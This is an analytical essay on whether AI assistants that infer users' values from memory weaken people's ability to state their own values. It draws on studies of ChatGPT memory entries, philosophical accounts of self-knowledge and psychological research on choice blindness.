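# Whether AI assistants that infer people's values weaken people's ability to state them

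## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. Some of this information is about what the user likes, wants or cares about, and the assistant uses it when she asks for advice. A long-term user will sometimes read the assistant's description of her values. It is an open question whether this makes people worse at describing their values themselves. The answer matters beyond the individual user because developers rely on what people say they want when training and correcting AI systems.

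Suppose a user named Ines has two job offers. A freight company would make her a manager, with a higher salary and a longer week, while a city library service pays less but would let her leave at five. For a year she has used an AI assistant with memory for cover letters, recipes and complaints about her boss, but she has never explicitly told it what she wants from work. When she describes the offers and asks which suits her, the assistant says the library job does, because she values time at home above advancement. A month later, a recruiter asks Ines what matters to her in a job, and she says, in the same words, that she values time at home above advancement.

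Ines's answer may be true, or it may repeat a sentence she once read on a screen. The recruiter cannot tell which, and Ines may not be able to either.

### How an assistant reaches a verdict

Preference inference means using a person's behaviour, conversation or past statements to estimate what she wants, without asking her outright. A preference signal is anything she says or does that a system uses as evidence, such as Ines's complaints about late meetings or her leaving the freight company's forms until the last evening. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. Values are broader than either. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating a value as a goal that guides a person across situations, whereas a preference is a selection of one thing over another. Ines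 prefers the library job, and time at home is one of her values if the assistant has inferred correctly.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which presents a design for assistants on personal devices, treats preferences as latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly and the assistant has to estimate them. They depend on context and may change as the person uses the assistant. The design represents each user with five numbers, one for the weight the user typically gives each of five dimensions of preference. On each occasion, the software has to work out which dimensions matter and what the user would want on them.

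ChatGPT's saved notes are ordinary sentences. The language model retains nothing between conversations, so the software has to add text about the user to the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) reproduced this setup in tests by putting a bulleted list of remembered facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

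ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, according to OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. The model wrote these notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews many past conversations and builds a picture of the user from them. The 2026 version is based on that process. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture, but the summary may leave details out, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. The page also lists files and connected email accounts among the possible sources.

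Some of these preferences were never stated as preferences. OpenAI counts "I'm vegetarian" as a preference, but also "I live near San Francisco", from which the model should infer that the user wants local suggestions. The model also acts on preferences more reliably than it did. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that adherence to preferences in OpenAI's own tests rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

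### What the notes contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memory entries ChatGPT had saved about its users. The study recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their records under European data-protection law and donated them. The records of 65 of the 80 contained 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without being asked, 52% contained psychological information about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what users had said.

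Dash and colleagues got the 96% figure by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" or "store" and counting an entry as unrequested if the message contained none. This search would have missed requests phrased in unusual ways, though a larger audit suggests that it missed few. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They allowed for misspellings and for commands in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and still found no command behind 95.36% of the entries. Both studies cover saved notes, the older form of memory, rather than background synthesis, which needs no request.

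The psychological entries are the most relevant to Ines. Dash and colleagues had a language model sort the entries by the mental states they describe, and checked a sample by hand. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded a desire, which includes preferences, aspirations and goals, and 11% recorded a belief, which includes a person's values. One note recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. In another example, the remark "I prefer work life balance" alone produced a saved note that the user had not asked for.

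The 84% measures how much wording a note shares with the user's whole history, which includes notes ChatGPT wrote earlier. The overlap falls to 47% when the note is compared with the current message alone. A language model acting as judge gave a more useful breakdown, rating 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, and the judge rated this note as weakly supported.

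Most notes, then, stay close to something the user said, but the assistant is still guessing when it applies a remark about one situation to another. Cahyono gave five models an everyday conversation, about a dinner menu for instance, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. When the models wrote their own notes, they included the remark in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and sometimes turned it into a general trait. GPT-6 Luna, for example, wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".

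Cahyono also gave the models twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. Adding a note that the user prefers short and simple answers raised this to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10% for GLM-5.3 Flash, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%. Some of the rise is probably because a short answer has little room for a trade-off. Whatever the reason, in these cases a note about answer style led the model to settle a question about the user's values for her.

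### Four things that erosion could mean

The fear that AI assistants' inferences about people's values weaken people's understanding of their own values combines at least four different concerns, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A report shift is a change in what a person says she wants or feels, caused by seeing a system's guess, whether or not the want or feeling itself changed. Without the assistant, Ines would have told the recruiter that she hopes to run something one day. After seeing the verdict, she talks about her evenings instead, though she may still have the ambition. Yun and colleagues observed something similar. Twenty people chatted with a bot for about a month, filled in a 57-item questionnaire on their values, and later saw how a model had answered the same items based on their chats. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of his country being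 secure and stable. The model had given it 2 because the subject had never come up. He read the model's reasoning and agreed with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Yun and colleagues consider this a clear case of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. It is certainly deference, which means accepting a system's judgment of oneself over one's own. It is less clear that he was wrong to defer, since his first answer may have been the careless one. A report can also shift without deference, through anchoring, in which a number or guess pulls a later judgment toward it even when the person does not mean to accept it.

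Value change means that what a person wants or cares about changes. Ines takes the library job, reads for a year that she guards her evenings, and finds that she no longer wants to run anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats this as a normal feature of personalisation, in which assistants update their picture of the user as she states or reveals preferences, and repeated use can influence the values themselves. Jobs and friends also change people's values. Ines might still describe her new outlook perfectly well.

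Skill loss is a fall in a person's ability to state her values unaided that persists after the assistant is gone. Suppose Ines gives up the assistant after five years. When someone asks what she wants from work, she says "balance, I suppose", cannot say what she would give up for it, and gives a different answer the following week. Disuse is when a person does not work out or state her values because the assistant makes it unnecessary, but she keeps the ability to do so. If this were true of Ines, she could still give as full an account of her values as ever during an evening with a good friend.

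Disuse and skill loss are easy to confuse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised systems may remove opportunities for deliberate choice, and states that autonomy requires the capacity to form, evaluate and revise preferences. Fewer opportunities amount to disuse, but it takes evidence to show that disuse weakens the capacity itself, which would be skill loss. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) distinguish outcomes from capacities. Someone short of time may let an assistant draft a public comment that misstates her view. She has then acted against her values, although she could still have written the comment herself.

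To tell the four apart, researchers would need to randomly assign a few hundred people in Ines's position to use the assistant or not, and make three kinds of observations of each person.

| | What she says soon after a verdict | Choices she later makes without the assistant | What she says after weeks without it, given time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report shift | Moves towards the verdict | Still fit what she would have said before | Specific; may drift back |
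| Value change | Moves towards the verdict | Fit the new statement | Specific, and keeps to the new statement |
| Skill loss | Vague, or copied from the verdict | Fit none of her statements well | Still vague, and differs from one week to the next |
| Disuse | Little, unless someone presses her | Much as before | As specific and steady as it ever was |

A report shift can still look like a value change in these tests. People like to act consistently with what they have said, so Ines might turn down the freight company only because she has told a recruiter about her evenings. Researchers who measure skill loss also have to choose how long it must persist to count as "lasting".

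Agreement between user and assistant can also mislead. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) summarises work with 38 people by researchers at MIT and Penn State, who observed chatbots mirroring users' values and political beliefs. If the verdict only repeats what Ines would have said without it, her later agreement is not evidence of erosion in any sense. The informative cases are those where the verdict differs from her earlier view.

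### The argument in four premises

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want or value, not on a faulty substitute. Much of this work depends on people's judgments. For example, developers train a model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to adjust an assistant. If people became less able to state their values, that might make alignment harder.

Premise 1: People's statements about their values carry information that the assistant lacks.

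Premise 2: Seeing the assistant's inference pulls a person's statement towards it.

Premise 3: Repeated reliance on such inferences makes people worse at stating their values unaided.

Premise 4: Alignment methods need statements that are independent of the assistant's inferences, and would not notice their loss.

Conclusion: Assistants that infer people's values will gradually deprive alignment of evidence it needs, and nobody will see it happening.

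Premise 1 matters because information could be lost if Ines's statement became a copy of the notes. She may know that her father is ill and that she will soon need money for his care, yet never have typed anything about it. Little would be lost if the notes already contained everything she could say.

A single conversation could confirm Premise 2, which is about report shift. Premise 3 is about skill loss, which would take months or years to appear. The obvious cause would be disuse, but people can keep an ability for a long time without using it.

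Premise 4 claims both that the methods need independent statements and that they would fail to detect the loss. Suppose that Ines's answer about time at home reaches the developer. It matches the assistant's guess only because the guess shaped it, but the match makes the guess look accurate. This is feedback contamination, in which a system learns from reports that were influenced by its own earlier guesses. It could happen through chat data, since OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on.

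The argument needs only one of Premises 2 and 3, because either one, with Premises 1 and 4, yields a version of the conclusion. The two versions would call for different remedies. If seeing the assistant's guess does the damage, a developer could ask Ines for her view before showing her the guess. That would not help if she could no longer form a view worth asking for. She would also have reason to mind losing that ability for her own sake, even if nobody ever trained a system on her answers.

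None of the premises involves a change in values. If Ines has really come to care more about her evenings, her statement is accurate, and a system that learns from it learns something true. Someone could still object to how she came to care more about them, but that objection would concern the assistant's influence on her rather than her ability to say what she values.

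## What a person knows when she can say what she values

According to Premise 1, people's statements about their values carry information that an assistant lacks. Whether this is true depends partly on how complete the assistant's records are. It also depends on what Ines is doing when she tells the recruiter that she values time at home. She might be reporting something she has observed in herself, drawing a conclusion from how she has behaved, or making a decision. Philosophers discuss these possibilities as questions about self-knowledge, by which they mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as beliefs, feelings and wants.

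### Looking inward

On the traditional view, Ines finds out what she wants by turning her attention inward. John Locke called this faculty "internal Sense" in 1689 because he thought it resembled seeing and hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes the modern version, in which a monitoring mechanism takes in mental states and produces representations of them. When Ines wants the library job, the mechanism detects the want and she comes to believe that she has it, though the mechanism can go wrong, as eyesight can.

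If this is right, Premise 1 is true at present, since Ines can observe her wants and the assistant can only infer them from her words and behaviour. But she has this advantage only because of how she and the assistant happen to be built. David Armstrong, who defended the view, accepted that one person's inner sense could in principle detect another person's mental states. A device that detected Ines's mental states in this way would provide the same kind of knowledge that she has, and if it were more reliable than she is, her own report would add little.

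Sydney Shoemaker objected that on this view a perfectly rational person could lack self-knowledge altogether, just as a rational person can be blind. He thought such "self-blindness" impossible. A self-blind woman would say things like "it's snowing but I don't believe that it is", and would watch herself take aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, that doesn't show how it does so, and it may still use inner sense. If Shoemaker is right, no assistant could make Ines wholly unable to tell what she wants while leaving her reason intact. But someone can be far from self-blind and still have only "balance, I suppose" to offer when a friend asks what she wants from work.

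### Inferring from behaviour

Gilbert Ryle denied in 1949 that people have a private means of knowing their own minds. He thought that people learn about themselves much as they learn about anyone else, by noticing behaviour, and that they know themselves better mainly because they are always there to watch. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Self-Knowledge* illustrates where this leads with a joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You feel fine! How do I feel?" The entry calls the behaviourist view untenable because nobody has to watch herself to know that she is in pain.

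The idea that people learn about their own minds by observing their behavior has held up better for wants than for pains, which are often more obvious. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, people infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, as an onlooker would. Ines might notice that she left the freight job's forms until the last evening and conclude that she does not want the job.

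Recent defenders of inference also allow private evidence. In Krista Lawlor's example, Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants another child, because they could express a longing or an idle daydream. So she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants one. Peter Carruthers proposes that people interpret themselves with the same "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding others.

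On an inferential account, Premise 1 is true to the extent that Ines has evidence the assistant lacks. She can draw on her inner speech, her reactions to imagined scenes, and her father's illness, which she has never typed about, while the assistant has a year of conversations that she has mostly forgotten. Winokur (2022) quotes a passage in which Shoemaker argues that if he had to work out his own goals from his behaviour, other people could usually work them out more efficiently themselves than by waiting for him to tell them. He concluded that self-knowledge helps people cooperate only because they do not get it by watching themselves. Someone who accepts the inferential account can instead conclude that an assistant with a good enough record need not wait for Ines to say what she values.

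According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salje argued in 2025 that some thoughts first occur to people in a form they cannot grasp, and that by trying to put these thoughts into words, people create new ones that they can grasp. If so, an assistant that gives Ines a finished sentence about her values does for her what would have helped her understand them. She may still be unclear about what she means by the sentence, even if it is true.

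### Making up one's mind

Agentialists think these accounts make Ines too much of a spectator. Many of them start from a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asked Evans whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would have to consider the same facts as if he were asked whether there will be one. He would think about armies and treaties, without examining his own mind. Philosophers call this method transparency, because the person looks through the belief to its subject matter. Richard Moran argued that the method yields knowledge because a person could not think rationally at all unless she were entitled to assume that her reasons shape her attitudes. So when she settles what the reasons support, she may take the result as what she believes.

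For wants, the question "Do I want the library job?" becomes something like "Is the library job worth taking?" Ines answers it by thinking about the salary, her father and what she would do with her evenings. When she then says "I want the library job", she is partly making up her mind. Victoria McGeer's version of agentialism relies less on reasons. It holds that a person who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, for instance by going when she gets the chance. McGeer argues that people can predict their own behaviour well because they can make the predictions come true.

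The step from beliefs to wants is the weak part of this account. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether Evans thought his method worked for anything except belief, and several critics doubt that it extends to desires. A smoker still has her craving after she concludes that smoking is not worth it, and she would be right to keep reporting it. The method seems to work better for values. It would be strange for Ines to value time at home while seeing no reason to protect it. A goal that guides someone across situations resembles an intention more than a craving, so agentialism is most plausible for the statements that matter most to Premise 1.

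Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised a different problem. Thinking about the world may create a new belief instead of revealing the one a person had before the question came up. An agentialist can accept this, but must then also accept that Ines's considered answer today may be a poor guide to what she wanted last week. A developer who wants to know whether last week's recommendation suited her might learn more from the log.

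Still, on the agentialist account, Premise 1 is true because the assistant's record, however long, does not contain a decision that Ines has yet to make. This has little to do with who has more evidence.

### First-person authority

Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing a person normally has when she says what she thinks, feels or wants. In *There's Something About Authority*, Casey Doyle (2021) holds that this authority belongs to what people say rather than to what they believe. The paper separates it from two claims that people often confuse with it. One is that beliefs about one's own mind are more likely to count as knowledge than beliefs about other minds, and the other is that people reach beliefs about their own minds by a method nobody else can use.

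Doyle explains it with two examples. Suppose an acquaintance tells you that Tom is very upset because the Houston Astros lost. If you know that Tom is not a baseball fan, you have reason enough to disbelieve it. But if a friend who never drinks coffee tells you that she wants a cup, you should take her at her word, even though her habits are evidence against her, unless you also have evidence that explains how she went wrong, such as signs that she is drunk or wants to fit in with the people she is with. To overrule someone about her own current state of mind, you need both evidence that she is mistaken and grounds for some explanation of the mistake.

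An assistant's verdict can easily fall short of this. In Yun and colleagues' study, one man deferred to the model about his country's security, though the only evidence against his own view was that he hadn't mentioned the subject in his chats. That is weak evidence that he was wrong, and it doesn't explain why he would be, so he had to supply the explanation himself.

However, first-person authority does not establish Premise 1. Doyle points out that a person could speak with authority even if she had no special way of knowing her own mind and her statements about it were not knowledge. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, think that this authority comes entirely from social rules about who may contradict whom. If they are right, a listener who told Ines "no, you don't" would be breaking a rule of conversation, but the assistant might still have been able to supply everything in her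 statement.

### Doyle's argument from unease

Doyle turned to AI in *Listening to algorithms* (2024). One might expect the argument to assume agentialism and conclude that people should not ask algorithms about themselves. In fact it goes the other way. Doyle starts from the sense that asking is out of place, and concludes that agentialism is the right account. The argument can take roughly this form:

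Step A: There is something out of place about handing an inquiry into one's own mind to AI.

The unease is similar to what people feel about algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, a person feels entitled to be treated as an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence.

Step C: Where the verdict is about her own mind, she really does have this entitlement.

Among accounts of first-person authority, only agentialism explains a person's entitlement to say what she values, because it holds that what she wants is partly up to her.

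Conclusion: There is reason to accept agentialism about self-knowledge and first-person authority.

Doyle's abstract goes straight from the feeling in Step B to an account that "can make good on this". Step C and the claim about rivals in Step D are therefore reconstructions, though the argument seems to need something like them.

Suppose a judge lengthens a defendant's sentence because a program reports that 90 of every 100 people with his age, address and record reoffend. The defendant can accept the figure and still object that he may be one of the other ten. More data of the same sort would not answer him, because his complaint is that the evidence concerns people like him rather than him in particular. He can also say that he can still choose not to reoffend. If an assistant tells Ines that people with her history want the library job, she can make both complaints too.

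Someone could resist Step A by explaining the unease differently. People may dislike consulting an algorithm about themselves because a company would hold the answers, or because they expect the answers to be wrong. Neither reason bears on the nature of wants. Readers can test this explanation by imagining a private, accurate system and checking whether they still feel uneasy. Some may well feel uneasy and others not, and those who don't have been given no reason to go on to the next step.

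Step B is also less convincing for assistants than for risk scores. Dash and colleagues found that most of what ChatGPT's memory holds about a user stays close to something that user said. A defendant whose own diary incriminates him cannot complain that the court judged him by other people's behaviour, and Ines is often in the same position. She can still object that she has not decided yet. A defendant cannot make that objection to a verdict of guilt, because he cannot now decide whether he robbed a shop last March. The comparison holds only for forecasts of reoffending, because the future is partly up to the defendant. That is very close to what Doyle is trying to prove about wants, so the parallel illustrates the conclusion more than it supports it.

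Step D is the easiest step to dispute. A defender of inference can say that Ines deserves the benefit of the doubt because she has heard her own inner speech and the assistant has not. Her entitlement would then shrink as the assistant's evidence grows, and the dispute would be about whether the entitlement people feel really would shrink. An opponent could also use a category proposed in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (Campbell, 2023), that of states that are neither active nor passive but still form part of a person's rational point of view on the world. If wants belong in this category, Ines could speak for hers without having made them.

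Agentialists also have to explain why making up one's mind should count as knowing one's mind. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a belief about where a dog is counts as knowledge only if it depends on where the dog actually is, whereas agentialists emphasise a person's control over what she is supposed to know.

### A correct verdict about leaving

A harder case than a choice of job shows the differences between the accounts more clearly. Hanna has lived with her partner for nine years and has never considered leaving him. An assistant with access to her messages, calendar and spending correctly tells her that she wants to leave.

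If people know their wants by inner observation, Hanna already had the want and had overlooked it. She has learned a fact about herself by taking the assistant's word for it, much as she might learn her blood pressure from a nurse. She can still look for the want herself. If she finds it, her own observation supports what the assistant told her. If she doesn't, the two conflict, and she has no obvious way to tell which is wrong.

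If people know their wants by inference, Hanna has learned a conclusion whose evidence she could have examined herself. Say she books work trips for the weeks when he is at home and keeps sending a friend links to small flats. She still has to check the inference and add evidence the assistant never had. She might do as Katherine did and imagine her first evening alone in one of those flats. If she feels relief, she knows about as well as anyone could that she wants to leave.

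For an agentialist it is less clear what the assistant was correct about, because Hanna has not weighed leaving and so has not concluded anything. Doyle (2019), in *Aiding self-knowledge*, proposes an answer for human experts. An expert's knowledge of someone's mind is sometimes proleptic, meaning that it is about attitudes the person would hold if she reflected in certain ways. The expert cannot simply pass this knowledge on, because self-knowledge cannot be proleptic. On this account, the assistant has correctly predicted what Hanna would conclude if she deliberated. She has learned that there is a question and how she would probably answer it, but she has yet to consider everything that bears on the answer, including whether he would change if she asked him to and what they have promised each other.

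Hanna could skip all this and tell a friend that she wants to leave because her assistant says so. Doyle (2019), in *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind*, argues that such deference is in some way second-best even when the verdict is true. Knowing one's attitudes in the first-person way involves knowing that one has them and finding that they make sense from one's own point of view. If the friend asks why she wants to leave, Hanna can cite only the assistant's evidence.

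But the agentialist description seems to leave something out. Perhaps Hanna's stomach has tightened at the sound of his key for two years. If so, part of wanting to leave seems to have been there before she thought about it. The word "want" covers both this kind of inclination and a considered preference, and the two can differ, since she might notice the inclination, attribute it to a bad winter and decide to stay. Her messages and spending are good evidence of the inclination, but they are evidence of the considered preference only to the extent that her deliberation is predictable.

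### Devices, friends and advice nobody can check

None of this shows that Hanna would be better off without the verdict. Leuenberger (2024), in *Track Thyself?*, examines activity trackers, genetic tests and the profiles behind recommendations and advertising, and asks what they add to three kinds of self-knowledge: impersonal, critical and relational. Technology can provide a lot of impersonal self-knowledge, although the information tends to be worst for marginalised groups. Relational self-knowledge includes knowing how others define us. Algorithms now inform decisions about jobs, health care and criminal justice, so a person has reason to find out how they classify her, even if the classification is wrong. Leuenberger is most doubtful about critical self-knowledge, because information from technology is typically hard to engage with critically.

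A post by Leuenberger on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog gives examples of how digital records can help people understand themselves. A man rereads his old text messages and realises that he comes across as aloof. A woman sees hiking listed as an interest in her Google advertising profile and wonders why it is there, and then whether she does like hiking. The profile has prompted a good question, which she still has to answer, and all three accounts can count that as useful. But she shouldn't take the profile as the answer, because such profiles are often inaccurate and it is hard to find out how a company produced them. Leuenberger thinks an honest conversation with a friend is often more helpful.

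Friends are a difficult case for Doyle because they also tell people who they are, and hardly anyone thinks it inappropriate to listen to them. *On Being Known* cites Anthony Kenny for the point that a close friend or spouse may predict a person's answers better than she can. If Hanna's sister may tell her that she wants to leave, it is not obvious why an assistant may not. Part of the reply is that deferring to people can also go wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate comes to believe it, although she in fact trusts her mother.

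A more hopeful reply is that a good friend or therapist makes a person think. According to *Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self*, a key difference between digital platforms and the earlier media through which people came to know themselves is that the platforms exclude self-reflection. This is a fair complaint about a music service, but a chatbot will discuss Hanna's marriage with her for as long as she likes. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, accepts that chatbots can support self-exploration by imitating conversation between people, but warns of "narrative deference" to them. The unease therefore seems to have more to do with what Hanna does with a verdict than with whether it came from a machine.

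Marinus Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends reliance on guidance even when nobody can follow or question the reasoning behind it. People already depend on deliberation they cannot reproduce. A patient without medical training takes a doctor's advice, and a court sometimes adopts another court's result without engaging with its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour. A child who doesn't understand the danger of a hot stove still avoids a burn if she keeps away because her parents told her to. Ferreira argues that relying on such arrangements need not undermine agency, because they let people accomplish more than they could alone.

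This argument depends on assumptions that hold for stoves but may not hold for values. Ferreira assumes that the process works and that its ends are worthwhile, and proposes to judge inscrutable processes by whether they reach those ends. Anyone can check whether a person has avoided a burn. But when Ines asks which job suits her, she is partly asking what her ends are, and the obvious way to check the assistant's answer is to ask her. That check is worthless if she has come to repeat what the assistant said. Ferreira's defence therefore works best once Ines has said what she wants and needs help with something like choosing a pension plan or a route to work. Agentialists can accept the objection that people also take their ends from others, such as parents or a church, and add that a borrowed value becomes a person's own only when she takes it up.

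In *Better than they know themselves?*, Liran Razinsky (2023) doubts that an algorithm could know people better than they know themselves, even though its knowledge may outperform theirs. A person experiences events as happening to her, cares about them and keeps reinterpreting them, whereas algorithmic knowledge consists of classifications and predictions that bypass all this. Human self-understanding is biased and full of gaps, but Razinsky considers these failures essential to being a subject, so knowledge that bypassed them would not be knowledge of the person.

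This is a reason for Ines not to treat the assistant's profile as a corrected version of herself, but a much weaker reason for a developer to rely on her statements. If her statements are as partial as Razinsky thinks, the profile may still be the better guide to which job she will be glad she took. Whether an adviser should serve that later Ines or the present one is a separate question.

### Whether a prediction can replace a statement

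The three accounts need not conflict. Some philosophers, called pluralists, think people know different mental states in different ways. People might observe their pains, infer many of their tastes and decide at least some of their values. Premise 1 would then fail first for tastes, since a music service may come to know better than Ines what she will enjoy. It would hold longest for values such as time at home.

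If people also know their values by inference, an accurate prediction of what Ines values can replace her own statement of it. Her words are then one more preference signal, useful only when they cover something the assistant has not seen, such as her father's illness. Losing the ability to state her values might still be bad for her, but alignment would lose only the evidence that no record captured. Much the same holds if people know their values by inner observation, provided a device could ever read Ines's wants as directly as she does.

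If agentialism is right, an accurate prediction of what Ines would decide cannot replace her statement, which expresses what she has decided and commits her to acting on it. Agentialism also makes it harder to distinguish a report shift from a value change. If saying "I value time at home" is partly a way of coming to value it, Ines may have adopted the value as she repeated the assistant's sentence to the recruiter, or she may only have recited the words. The recruiter would hear the same sentence either way, so he would learn more by asking what she would give up to spend her evenings at home.

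## How well people state their preferences without an assistant

Anyone judging whether assistants erode people's ability to state their preferences needs to know how well people do so without one. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. Their results suggest that people do it poorly, although critics have weakened several of those findings. Ines might say "I want the library job", which states a preference, or "I want it because I value time at home", which also explains it. People seem to be much worse at explaining their preferences than at stating them.

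### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it, and a stocking's weave is a more plausible reason than its position.

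If people explain their choices using general beliefs about what influences people, an outsider should be able to explain those choices equally well. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Different versions included or left out details such as her being attractive or having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants saw no file and guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their accounts correlated at −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

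This counts against Premise 1 for people's statements about why they chose something, because those statements may contain only what a stranger could have supplied.

However, each woman read only one version of the file, so the true effects are averages over groups. Nobody could tell whether the coffee had changed a particular woman's opinion, and someone with unusual reasons could have reported them correctly and still looked wrong. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that people can fairly be expected to report only the process. A shopper who chose the last pair because it felt smoother, and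 says so, has described her thinking correctly even if it felt smoother only because it came last.

Nisbett and Wilson also do not extend their scepticism to preferences. They accept that people know their own history, sensations, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. On their view, Ines can be right that she wants the library job but wrong about why. Her remark about time at home is harder to classify because it is partly an evaluation and partly an explanation.

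### Why people want help with an email

People's explanations of when they want help from AI have the same weakness. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of invented situations to 50 people who handle email at work and asked in which one they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Each person made 15 comparisons. The 16 situations covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether it was hard to answer, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether the request was routine or novel. Participants then ranked the features by how much each had mattered.

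Across the 16 situations, how strongly people wanted help correlated at 0.60 with the effort a reply required and at about zero with urgency. Yet participants ranked urgency first. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices by giving each feature a fixed weight. Weights based on the rankings (40% for urgency, 30% for effort) predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, and equal weights predicted 58.9%. Weights based on the choices themselves (0% for urgency, 55% for effort) predicted 61.3%.

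Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, where 1 is most important. The weights of 40% and 30% turn this near-tie into a clear difference. Lai and colleagues also scored the weights based on choices on the same 750 choices from which they had derived them, which gave those weights an advantage. And a correlation of zero can hide influences that cancel out. Participants wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent novel ones. This pattern was not statistically significant, but urgency may make people want more help with routine emails and less with novel ones. If so, a participant who said that urgency mattered to her could have been right.

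Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations become more stereotyped over time. Lai and colleagues' participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice and in 66% of their comments at the end. But each later comment covered almost three times as many themes, which would account for most of the rise. The safest conclusion is that a developer who relied on the participants' rankings would have done no better than one who treated all four features alike.

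### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they are given something other than what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. When they did not notice, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these reasons as specific, emotional and confident as those given for real choices, and some participants praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues named the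 effect choice blindness.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, in which people have more at stake than in a choice between two strangers' faces. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants corrected almost half of the reversals, and they corrected more when their opinions were more extreme, but people who had given the most extreme rating possible still missed almost a third.

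In these results, someone who misses a swap looks the same as someone who notices it and keeps quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to tell the two apart by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the computer later showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants picked out most of the others, bringing the total to 92%, and rarely picked out a trial without a swap. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention at the time. Of the ten people who had mentioned no swaps, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

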